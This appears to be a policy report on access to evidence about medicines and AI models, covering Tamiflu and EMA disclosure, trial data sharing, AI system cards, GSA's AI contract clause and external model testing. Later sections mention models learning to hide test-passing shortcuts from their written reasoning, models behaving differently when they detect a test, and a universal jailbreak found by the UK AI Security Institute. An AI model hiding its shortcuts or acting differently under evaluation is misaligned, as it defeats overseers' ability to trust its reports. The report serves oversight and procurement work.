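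Roche handed over the remaining reports in 2013, and the full Cochrane review appeared in April 2014. It found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and caused more nausea and vomiting. The reviewers found no reduction in hospital admissions, the benefit that mattered most to the governments that had bought the drug.

Defenders of the drug replied with their own analysis of patient records from nine trials, which Dobson and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2015. Roche funded the work through an intermediary. Among patients with confirmed flu, the researchers found that those on Tamiflu had fewer chest complications needing antibiotics than those on placebo, and fewer hospital admissions (0.6% against 1.7%).

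The Cochrane reviewers and Dobson and colleagues disagreed about which patients to count. The reviewers counted everyone who received Tamiflu, because doctors usually prescribe it before knowing whether a patient has flu. Dobson and colleagues focused on infected patients, because an antiviral cannot help people who do not have the virus. The reviewers distrusted that subgroup because investigators diagnosed flu partly from patients' antibodies. If Tamiflu reduces antibody production, the patients diagnosed with flu in the Tamiflu and placebo groups are no longer comparable. Later evidence favours the reviewers on hospital admissions. Hanula and colleagues pooled 15 trials in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2023 and found no significant reduction in admissions, even among infected patients. However, few people in these trials went to hospital, so a modest benefit remains possible.

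A government that had insisted on the full reports before ordering would have faced the same uncertainty, but it would at least have known about it and might have bought less or paid less.

### Why publication stopped for almost five years

EMA's policy of automatic publication, Policy 0070, ran for only about two years before the agency suspended publication. EMA was moving from London to Amsterdam because the United Kingdom was leaving the EU, and it paused the work to keep its essential business going. It published the last reports under the original scheme on 4 December 2018. During the pandemic, EMA published reports on COVID-19 products, but for other medicines it resumed only with those that its committee assessed from September 2023 onwards. The first of these reports went online in January 2024.

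The move and the pandemic explain the timing of the suspension. EMA could set Policy 0070 aside when staff were short because it is the agency's own policy and not a statute. Wieseler and colleagues had argued in 2013 that a legal requirement to publish would be a clearer solution. During the suspension, the published evidence went out of date. Paludan-Müller and colleagues searched the website in November 2019 and again in June 2020 and found no new applications. They concluded that reviewers of cancer drugs should ideally use study reports as their main source on harms, but that poor access made this unfeasible.

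EMA restarted publication in two steps, according to EMA (2024) and its later guidance. The first covered only medicines with a new active substance. The second, which began with committee opinions in May 2025, added other new applications and extensions of existing licences, for example to a new disease. Generics and biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs) are still excluded, although the first year's releases had included some. LexBlog notes that such applications usually contain limited clinical data.

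The scheme is now larger than it was before the suspension. EMA published more than 2.4 million pages from 92 procedures in 2025, according to its *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025*. That is nearly twice as many pages as in the policy's first year.

EMA does not automatically go back to the medicines it approved during the suspension, however. It processes their data and publishes them on its website only after someone requests them on a web form. The scheme never covered drugs whose makers applied for a licence before 2015, which include many of the medicines people take every day. The British doctor and campaigner Ben Goldacre objected to this limit in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Orlistat side effects were underreported, study shows*: "No doctor in the world prescribes only drugs approved after 2014."

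EMA has also been slow to publish the reports it does cover. It aims to publish them within 60 days of the European Commission's licensing decision. For the cancer trials that Paludan-Müller and colleagues studied, all from before the suspension, the median delay was 1.2 years.

### Waiting for an answer

Researchers have to file a request for anything outside the automatic scheme. Doshi and Jefferson (2016), in *Open data 5 years on*, tracked 12 requests they made to EMA between January 2011 and May 2015. EMA completed nine of them, in a median of 43 weeks. The fastest took 17 weeks, and the slowest, which concerned two pandemic flu vaccines, took 186 weeks, or more than three and a half years. Two requests were still open when the researchers stopped tracking them, and EMA refused the other one, even after an appeal.

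EMA's service got worse as requests increased. In response to the first request, for Tamiflu reports, it released 25,453 unredacted pages in four batches. A May 2014 request for reports on two vaccines and an antiviral was still incomplete the following June, after 22 batches averaging 289 pages each. Small batches burden recipients, who have to reassemble each report and have only 15 working days to contest the redactions in each batch. The number of requests had nearly doubled after the first two years, while the pages released per month fell from about 70,000 to 44,000. At first, five employees handled the requests alongside other duties. EMA set up a full-time team of 12 in 2013, but the batches kept shrinking.

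These two people were unusually persistent, and some of their requests were very large, so 43 weeks may not be typical. But capacity still seems to be the main obstacle, judging by EMA's own figures. In 2025 it received 732 requests and closed 475, some of them from earlier years. It refused only 14, ten of them to protect commercial interests. It had not started on another 421 in its queue.

Researchers share that queue with the drug industry, which once opposed disclosure. In 2025, drug companies filed 336 requests, consultants and lawyers 151, and universities and research institutes 137. Doshi and Jefferson proposed a cheap improvement, a public list of the documents EMA holds on each drug, so that people could request the right ones the first time. The agency closed 52 requests in 2025 because it did not have the document.

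### Patient records, which EMA never released

A study report contains the company's calculations, but an outsider needs the individual patient data to repeat them. EMA was supposed to release these data in the second phase of Policy 0070, which it has never begun. Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, attribute the standstill to Brexit and the agency's move. Patients' privacy also makes release harder, because someone must first make sure that no reader can identify a participant.

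Anyone who wants the records has to ask the companies. Siebert and colleagues tested how well that works. They listed the 292 main studies behind medicines that the EU had approved on EMA's advice from 2017 to 2019, randomly selected 62, and wrote to each sponsor up to four times. When a sponsor sent data, one researcher assembled them with the trial protocol, and a second, who had not seen the published results, reanalysed them. Two others then compared the new results with the published ones.

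The researchers received usable data for 10 of the 62 studies after a median of 253 days, partly because their own lawyers had to review the terms. All ten re-analyses led to the same conclusions as the originals. This is weak evidence about the other 52, because companies may be more willing to share data when they are sure of the result. The researchers reported that 16% of the studies were reproducible, counting every study without data as a failure. That figure is a fair measure of what an outsider can verify, but the remaining 84% should not be read as an error rate.

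In 2013 the main American and European industry associations committed their members to share patient data with qualified researchers. But *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* (Modi, Kichenadasse and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than half of the trials supporting the 115 cancer drugs FDA approved over ten years were not open to data requests. For three of the best-selling drugs, nivolumab, pembrolizumab and pomalidomide, 90% of the trials were not open.

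Companies gave several reasons for not sharing patient data. Some were still following up patients or waiting for approval in both the US and Europe, and some had consent forms that did not clearly allow sharing. Ongoing follow-up is the weakest reason. Modi and colleagues argue that results complete enough to support a licence are complete enough to share, even if the company continues to track the patients for years. No US or EU rule requires companies to share patient data, so they face no penalty for declining.

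### Regulators that kept their files closed

EMA's policies cover only the medicines that pass through EMA. National agencies license many others, and a study from 2018 and 2019, cited by Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk, found that the German, Finnish and Polish regulators refused access to study reports on grounds of confidentiality. EMA and the heads of the national agencies had agreed on common guidance in 2012 about what counts as a commercial secret, but not every agency applied it. The 2020 judgments did not directly bind the national agencies, because the EU law behind them governs documents that EU bodies hold. Two drugs of the same type could therefore have very different public records, depending on which agency licensed each one.

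Within a few years, Canada went from withholding trial data to publishing it. *Quality and Quantity of Information in Summary Basis of Decision Documents* (Habibi and Lexchin, 2014) describes the earlier policy, under which Health Canada, the national regulator, released no trial data without the company's agreement and published its own summaries instead. Habibi and Lexchin checked 161 of these summaries, which covered 456 trials. The summaries gave full dropout figures for only 8 of the trials, although patients often drop out because of side effects. The summary for one childhood vaccine mentioned 11 studies but described only two.

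Vanessa's Law, a 2014 Canadian statute, allowed Health Canada to disclose confidential data to people who work to protect public health. Peter Doshi used it to request reports on three HPV vaccines and two flu drugs, including Tamiflu. Health Canada agreed on the condition that he sign a confidentiality agreement. He refused, as he had with Roche, and sued. In July 2018 the Federal Court ruled for him in *Doshi v. Canada*. The judge found a blanket confidentiality requirement unreasonable under a law intended to make trial data more open.

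Under new regulations from March 2019, most of the clinical information in an application stops being confidential once Health Canada has made its decision, and the department publishes it. This disclosure has a firmer legal basis than EMA's, because a department cannot set aside a regulation as easily as an agency can suspend its own policy.

In the United States, with few exceptions, FDA still treats study reports as confidential commercial information and does not release them under the country's freedom of information law. Modi and colleagues found that FDA had no policy for sharing the reports and encouraged companies to publish them voluntarily, because it would struggle with the logistics of publishing them itself. EMA's queue shows that the logistics are a real concern, but Health Canada's programme suggests that a regulator can manage them.

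FDA is more open about its own reasoning. It has long posted many of its staff reviews of approved drugs, and in July 2025 it began publishing its rejection letters, starting with more than 200. In September 2025 it added 89 and said it would release new ones soon after sending them. Before July 2025, the public mostly relied on the company's account of a rejection. Lurie and colleagues, then at FDA, compared 61 rejection letters with the companies' press releases in a 2015 paper in *The BMJ* and found that the releases left out most of the agency's objections. The letters include those objections but not the trial data, so nobody outside can judge whether the objections were justified.

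### Summary results and weak enforcement

The US and the EU also require companies to post a summary of each trial's results on a public registry. This is a much smaller requirement than publishing a study report, and the law is clear, but compliance has been poor where nobody enforced it.

The US duty to report trial results dates from 2007. In a 2020 *Lancet* study, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined 4,209 trials with results due and found that 41% had reported within the one-year deadline and 64% had reported at all. FDA can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day, but it didn't send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021, over 13 years after Congress passed the law, so sponsors that ignored the deadline in those years took very little risk.

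In Europe, outside pressure has recently led to some progress. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that an academic study discussed in May 2026 found half of medicine trials in breach of the EU's new reporting law. Twenty health groups wrote to the agency in June, and it announced a set of measures in July. It now publishes regular figures on overdue results. In the latest figures, from autumn 2026, fewer than 10% of the trials due to report had no results.

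The two figures are not directly comparable. EMA counts missing results, and regulators do not appear to check whether the documents sponsors upload contain everything the law requires. Earlier research found that some of these documents lacked basic outcome data. Deadline extensions, which outsiders cannot easily see, also complicate the count.

Sponsors now get automatic reminders before and after a deadline, but Bruckner sees no sign that the reminders escalate to formal warnings. National regulators are responsible for enforcement, and at least one of them could not identify which of its trials were overdue until EMA fixed the problem this year.

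## Documents vendors write, and what buyers can put in a contract

The system card is the one safety document about an AI model that buyers can usually read without asking for it. In it, the developer describes the model, its tests and its known risks. Like a clinical study report, it is a company's account of its own product. But regulators prescribe the outline of a study report, while developers mostly choose what goes into a system card, apart from what a few recent AI statutes require. Buyers who want more have to ask the vendor, and they can use a contract to turn the answer into an obligation.

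### Reading a system card, field by field

The format goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), in which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that a short document accompany every released model. Developers of the most capable models now write cards of a hundred pages or more, with long chapters on misuse and what the model does when it works unsupervised. A vendor fact sheet, such as the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet, is much shorter and describes the whole product, but it shares most of its fields with a model card.

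| Field | What the company typically writes | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Which model or product this is, and its release date | Whether it matches the version in the contract |
| Intended use | Tasks the product is for, and tasks it is not for | Whether the buyer's own use is on the list |
| Training data | Broad categories, such as public web pages and licensed text | Very little |
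| Test results | Scores on public tests and on the company's private ones | Public tests, by running them again |
| Safety tests | How often the model went along with harmful requests | A sample of the same behaviour, if the terms of use allow it |
| Known limits | Failures the company found and decided to mention | Whether those failures occur, but not whether there are others |
| Updates | How often the product changes and how customers hear of it | Only the company's record over time |

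The hospital with the triage assistant would learn most from the first two rows. If the card describes last spring's model and the vendor has since switched to a newer one, none of its scores apply. A general-purpose model's card is also unlikely to list emergency triage as an intended use, in which case the vendor has to explain why the model is fit for it.

Test scores in a card are harder to check than they look. A score depends on the exact instructions the model received, the number of attempts it had, the tools it could use and the method of grading. If the card leaves these out, a hospital that reruns the test and gets a lower score can't tell whether the reported score was wrong or its own test was different. A high score can also mean that the test questions were in the training data, which only somebody who can search that data can rule out.

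The most serious gap is unreported tests. Reviewers of the orlistat trials could compare the company's report with the trial protocol, but a system card has no such protocol. Some developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to certain tests in advance, but these mostly cover extreme dangers such as help with biological weapons. If a developer ran ten tests of medical advice and published only the best four, readers of the system card couldn't tell that the other six existed.

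### How much developers disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have measured how complete AI developers' disclosures are. The newest edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), appeared in December 2025. It uses 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company either does or does not disclose, covering how the company built the model, the model's capabilities and risks, and what happens after release. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13, giving each a chance to clarify its practices. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the 13 submitted their own reports for the index. The team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

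The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The companies disclosed the least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

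The fall in the average score overstates the decline in transparency, for two reasons. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators, making several of them harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Some companies did become more secretive, but the averages don't show by how much.

The index gives a company credit for disclosing a fact, even if the fact is that its model performs badly. A buyer therefore can't tell from IBM's 95 whether its model is safer than one from Anthropic or Google. Some indicators also matter more to researchers than to a hospital. The team scored OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which their developers have since replaced.

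The three companies that scored highest in the ranking, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This is encouraging for buyers, because these companies may disclose more when their customers ask more questions. Stanford HAI says that disclosure depends on how much each company cares about it, and that the industry as a whole has little incentive to disclose. Both explanations could be right if business customers are part of the reason a company cares.

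Even what developers disclose can be hard to find. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, examined how 13 developers document the use and effects of their models after release, including incidents and breaches of their policies. The two researchers went through more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). A hospital's purchasing department cannot do that for every product, so it makes sense to ask the vendor to put the relevant facts in one place.

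### What only the developer can know

Outsiders learn some facts about a model only if the developer volunteers them, such as whether training penalised the model's written reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as a shortcut that passes a test without doing the task. If a developer penalises shortcuts during training and accidentally applies the penalty to the written reasoning itself, the model might learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them.

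No customer could work this out, because customers see only a model's answers and at most some version of its reasoning. They do not see the training, and they have no copy of the model trained without the penalty to compare it with. This information would still matter a good deal to them. If the triage assistant showed the nurse its reasons for each suggestion, the hospital would want to know whether training had taught the underlying model to leave some reasons out.

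A developer that discovered it had accidentally trained a model on the model's own written reasoning could leave this out of the system card, and the card would look just as complete. A buyer can at least ask in writing whether the developer trained the model this way, deliberately or by mistake. If the vendor passes the question to the developer and gets no answer, that silence is also informative.

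### What cities and school districts get when they ask

Most public buyers are small, and several studies have looked at how they fare. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed employees of seven US cities. They found that much of the AI in city offices never goes through a normal purchasing process. Some of it costs too little to trigger a review, some arrives as a free trial, and some is a feature that a vendor adds to software the city already has. In all these cases, the city never gets the chance to refuse that a buyer would normally have.

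For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Goodman filed 42 public records requests in 23 states about six prediction programs that governments use in areas such as sentencing and child welfare. They learned little about how most of the programs worked. Trade secrecy was one obstacle, but in many cases the agency had never asked the vendor for the information or had kept no record of it. Requesters cannot use a public records law to get a document the government does not have, much as EMA could not release Tamiflu reports it had never requested from Roche.

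A vendor may also refuse to disclose how its software works. The Houston school district rated its teachers with software from the company SAS, and could dismiss them based on the ratings. SAS would not show its algorithms to the teachers, or even to the district that was paying for the software. When the teachers sued, a federal judge ruled in 2017 that their claim could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He thought that if the secrecy made the ratings unfair, the remedy was for the district to stop using them, and that SAS did not have to reveal anything. The district settled, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

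The vendor in that case kept its secret, and the buyer could no longer use the product. A buyer whose decisions affect people's rights therefore has a strong reason to settle access before it signs. It can also argue to the vendor that a product is worth less if a court may stop the customer from using it.

Official guidance does not always help buyers know what to ask for. In *Buying AI* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that guidance for UK local councils was scattered over many documents and unclear about basic terms such as fairness. The GovAI Coalition wrote one form for all its members, so that a small town asks vendors the same questions as San José does. But Kuehnert and colleagues found many blanks in completed FactSheets, which suggests that a good form is not enough when vendors can leave fields empty and still make the sale.

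### One clause, three versions

The US federal government is in a much stronger position. Its purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, and vendors badly want to be on them. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1. During 2026 GSA wrote a standard clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for buying large language models. It published a draft in March, a heavily revised one in June and the final text at the end of September.

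The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), dealt more with control than with evidence. It gave the government a licence to use a system for any lawful purpose, and did not let the system refuse a request because of the vendor's own policies. As background, Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the Defense Department had demanded to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", and that after the dispute federal agencies were ordered to stop using the company's technology. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objected that developers build safety limits into a model during training, so a vendor cannot cleanly switch them off for one customer. The episode suggests that a powerful buyer will not always use its power in favour of safety.

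In June GSA narrowed the licence and retitled the clause to refer to safeguarding data (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). The three versions differ on several points that affect what an agency can find out and how it can respond.

| | March draft | June draft | In force from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | On request, in line with the federal framework for managing AI risk | On request, but not source code, model weights or trade secrets | On request, including testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" |
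| Suspension | If the system fails the "unbiased AI principles" | Until the vendor has dealt with performance problems | At any time |
| Flow-down | The vendor answers for its service providers | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |

The "unbiased AI principles" come from a July 2025 executive order that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. GSA cut the list of principles from the final text, but according to *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), vendors must still provide related documentation and testing methods when an agency asks.

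Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the exemption for trade secrets among the changes GSA made in June, after industry had objected to the first draft. The exemption may have survived into the final text, since Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) does not list its removal among the main changes between June and October. That is only weak evidence, because GSA did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison. The executive order also suggests that part of the exemption survived, because under it agencies should, where practicable, avoid requiring vendors to disclose model weights or other sensitive technical data.

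Few agencies could do anything with model weights, so an agency loses little by letting a vendor withhold them. But an exemption for trade secrets could let the vendor withhold the documents the agency needs most, because unpublished test results can meet the legal definition of a trade secret. Much depends on who decides what qualifies. EMA learned to make drug companies identify each passage they wanted to withhold and explain how disclosure would harm them, and most of their claims then failed. An agency could write the same procedure into an order, requiring the vendor to list what it is withholding, give a reason for each item, and show contested items to a named official under a confidentiality agreement.

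### What a federal agency can now find out

The strongest new right is the right to test. According to Will, an agency may run its own automated tests of whether the model is safe, truthful and unbiased, and may add any other criteria. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that these tests apply to the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for its government users. The vendor must make best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces. Testing the deployed system is more useful than testing the bare model, because it also covers the vendor's instructions and filters.

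The vendor must also report, within seven calendar days, any material change that weakens safety guardrails, makes answers less truthful or accurate, or increases bias. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and what harm the vendor found. Few of the cities in Johnson and colleagues' study could have expected a vendor to agree to similar terms.

But the duty has two weak points. The seven days run from when the vendor identifies the change, so agency staff may have used the weakened product for weeks before the agency hears of it. And a vendor that does not look for such changes will not identify any. An agency that relies on the notice should therefore ask how often the vendor retests its product, and after which events. The deadline for reporting a material violation of the clause itself is shorter, at 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language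 of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley.

Before the vendor retires or replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor while the old model is still running, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava warns private buyers not to read "reasonable efforts" as a guarantee. If the model belongs to another company, the vendor may not control the timing, and it only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor. For example, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. An agency that heard within a week would have had time for a full 30-day trial if its own tests were ready.

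For AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, the vendor must supply a summary of the recorded actions, including the sources the system retrieved and how it chose among models, to the extent the system records these. GSA added that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". It was right to be cautious, because a model may have learned to leave its shortcuts out of the reasoning it writes down.

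If an agency does not like what it finds, it can stop using the product immediately. The final text lets the government suspend use at any time and for any reason, whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems. The financial threat is smaller, because if the government terminates a contract over the vendor's failure, the vendor pays for removing the system only up to 25% of the value of the affected order.

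### How far the terms reach up the supply chain

A federal agency usually buys from a reseller or integrator, one or more contracts away from the model's developer. This is the triage hospital's problem on a larger scale. GSA addresses it through flow-down, which requires contractors to pass the same terms on to their suppliers. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the June draft would have extended the terms to the whole supply chain, including companies with no direct contract with the government.

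Vendors disliked this more than almost anything else in the draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that an integrator cannot guarantee or disclose what the model's owner controls. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues the same about training data. This is the industry's strongest objection because it is true, but it is a reason to put the duty on the developer rather than for the government to go without the information.

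Open-weight models raised another difficulty because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and may not know who uses them. PSC (2026), which represents companies that sell services to the government, called the flow-down duties unworkable for such developers, and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026) wanted an exemption for them. The head of external affairs at Nvidia, which publishes open models itself, instead proposed that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

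GSA largely adopted Nvidia's position. Under the final text, a company counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles government data. That covers a developer that runs its model on its own servers and receives an agency's questions there, but apparently not one whose published weights the vendor has downloaded, since that developer receives no government data. The rule is sensible for protecting data but awkward for obtaining safety evidence, because the company that trained the model knows the most about it, whether or not it receives an agency's files. GSA also set the main vendor's duty to check its suppliers at "best efforts", supported by written statements from subcontractors.

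### Who objected, and to what

Palantir called for GSA to withdraw the clause, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Microsoft and Nvidia among the others with serious objections to the June draft. PSC asked for a phased start and warned about the burden of compliance. The Association for Competitive Technology asked for a standard that varied with risk. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, saw many improvements in the final text but still thought parts of it could keep technology companies out of the federal market.

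That last fear deserves some weight, since a buyer that asks for too much may have fewer vendors to choose from. But several of the most burdensome demands had been dropped by October. For instance, the clause no longer covers AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and two other civil society groups had written to GSA with a different complaint. They feared an administration could use the "unbiased AI principles" to punish companies for their models' political answers, and they were relieved to see most of that language go. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know what the phrase meant. She wanted requirements that contractors and reasonably educated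 members of the public could understand. Because the phrase is undefined, vendors cannot document that they comply with it, whereas they can test for false statements about drug doses and report the result.

CDT praised the final text for protecting government data, which is the subject of most of the clause. The vendor promises reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. If the agency wants a limit on the error rate, it has to set one itself.

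### What the federal memoranda and European clauses add

The clause rests on instructions from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Its memorandum M-25-22, of April 2025, told agencies to write contracts that let them keep testing and monitoring AI after they have bought it. It also barred vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. M-26-04, of December 2025, applied the executive order on unbiased models and set out a minimum package of documents that agencies should obtain for a language model:

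- a policy on acceptable use
- a model card, system card or data card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report problems

An agency that needs more than the minimum package can ask how the developer trained the model, what its evaluations found and what other companies have changed since. The big developers can easily supply the minimum package because they already publish most of it, so an agency that requests nothing else will know little more than the public does. GSA's clause goes further mainly through its testing and notice provisions, which produce information that a system card cannot contain.

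Public buyers in Europe can use a different template. A group of procurement specialists convened by the European Commission published updated model contractual clauses for AI in March 2025, building on a set that the city of Amsterdam had written for its own suppliers. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for the rest. In the full version, the supplier promises the buyer much of what the EU's AI Act requires, including risk management, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, and suitable accuracy and robustness. The supplier also agrees to cooperate with audits and to help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people they affect.

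The European clauses have stricter documentation requirements than GSA's. They were written for buyers such as schools and benefits offices, which may have to justify decisions to citizens, so they require explanations that GSA's do not. GSA's clauses are stronger after the sale, because they set fixed deadlines for notice and include a right to suspend use at any time. Amsterdam's original clauses also addressed trade secrecy. The city could share general information about a system's design and purpose with residents, but the supplier had to show technical details such as source code only for an audit and in confidence.

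The European clauses are voluntary, however, and much of their content is in annexes that the parties must fill in. If a buyer leaves the required accuracy blank, the vendor promises suitable accuracy but the contract sets no level to measure it against. A small buyer also has to persuade the vendor to sign. GSA does not have that problem, because its clause overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service, and a vendor that rejects the clause cannot sell language models through GSA's new contracts.

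### When the law fills in the form

US hospitals have had help of another kind. In a rule known as HTI-1, which it completed in December 2023, the federal office for health information technology required disclosure from companies whose electronic record systems it certifies. Nearly all US hospitals use certified systems. From January 2025, a company that supplied a predictive tool as part of such a system had to give its users 31 facts about it. They include:

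- what the tool predicts, for which patients, and when not to use it
- what data its developers trained it on, and how well those data represent the intended patients
- how they checked it for fairness and validity, and with what results
- how often they update and retest it

This is close to the form that the GovAI Coalition sends to vendors, except that a company could lose its certification for leaving this one blank. The company had to supply some items, such as results from an outside validation, only if they existed, and could otherwise state that it had none. That statement is still useful, because a hospital that reads "no external validation" knows what to test for itself. The companies also had to publish a summary of how they manage the risks of these tools, but the 31 facts went only to users, which is close to confidential disclosure.

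The rule imposed no duty on a vendor that sells a separate product to a hospital, as the triage vendor does, unless the record company supplied that product as part of its own certified system. The office also focused more on whether a company had filled in the fields than on whether the answers were right.

In December 2025, about a year after the requirement came into force, the same office proposed to drop it. The proposal, HTI-5, would remove more than half of the office's certification criteria, including the "model card" duties for AI, to reduce the burden on software companies. The office took comments until 27 February 2026. EMA's publication policy stopped when the agency ran short of staff, but here the regulator questioned the duty itself. A hospital that had copied the 31 questions into its own contracts would keep its right to the answers until those contracts ran out, even if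 the office dropped the requirement.

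## Testing a model without receiving a copy of it

Outsiders need to test a company's model themselves to check what the company writes about it. The simplest arrangement would be to send them a copy, but a copy can leak, and the developer cannot get it back. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. Somebody then put the whole model on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, including its weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and uses to compute every answer.

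Under structured access, the model stays on the developer's computers, and outsiders use it through an interface that permits some operations and blocks others. Toby Shevlane set out the idea in 2022, mainly as a way to let people use powerful models without being able to copy or alter them. In 2023 Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager asked what researchers would need from such an interface. According to Hurel and colleagues, Bucknall and Trager distinguished between sampling a model's answers, inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it and modifying it, and found it largely unclear which functions would help researchers most.

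In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of access for testing whether a model could help someone do serious harm. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sorts access by its depth, the documents that come with it and the time allowed. It starts with the level of access any customer has.

### What ordinary queries can prove

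Anyone with an account can send a model a question and read the answer. This black-box access lets the triage hospital test how the assistant responds to patients like its own, which is what it most needs to know. It reveals few secrets, because every customer sees the same kind of output. The main risk is distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of queries and training a rival on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models. But a paying customer can do it too, so the risk is a weak reason to refuse a tester.

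The 3/*n* rule, used earlier to calculate how many summaries it would take to confirm Pieces's error rate, limits every black-box test. Suppose a tester runs *n* independent cases and the model fails none of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants to know how high *p* could be before that probability falls below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

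A tester who runs 300 tests without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%. A rate of 1% would still mean 1,000 failures in 100,000 uses. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is under 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. One failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. A small test will also probably miss a rare fault. If the assistant mishandles one patient in 1,000, a tester who runs 300 cases has only a 26% chance of seeing it at least once.

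All this assumes that the cases are independent. If the tester took ten patient cases and reworded each one 30 times, and the model treats all versions of a case alike, they count as only ten tests. Ten tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

The cases must also be a random sample of real use. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, recommends that a test of a customer-facing product resemble real use in format, style and difficulty. Textbook descriptions of a heart attack would not meet that standard for a product used in an emergency department, where patients leave out details and misspell words.

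The grading has to be reliable too. Evaluators often use another model to grade, because 30,000 answers are too many for people to read. If the grader misses half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles, and 300 tests with no detected failures support only a claim of "under 2%". NAAIMES advises evaluators to check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample.

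Finally, the model has to be the same in the test as in use, and models may behave differently when they detect a test.

The 3/*n* rule assumes random sampling, but a determined attacker searches for a request that works and then reuses it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the institute's experts found a "universal jailbreak", a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. If a tester had sent 30,000 plainly worded requests and the model had refused them all, the rule would have given a low upper bound on the failure rate, even though the jailbreak would still have worked.

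Attackers can also keep trying. An attack that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000, by the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule, and a program can make 3,000 attempts cheaply. For misuse, then, a tester should report who tried to break the safeguards, what tools they used, how long they spent, and what each success cost. OpenAI recommends reporting the cost per success because a low success rate can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap.

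Effort matters just as much when testing what a model can do. In one of AISI's simulated networks, raising a model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A tester who used the lower limit would have underestimated the model, so a result like this is only a lower bound on its abilities.

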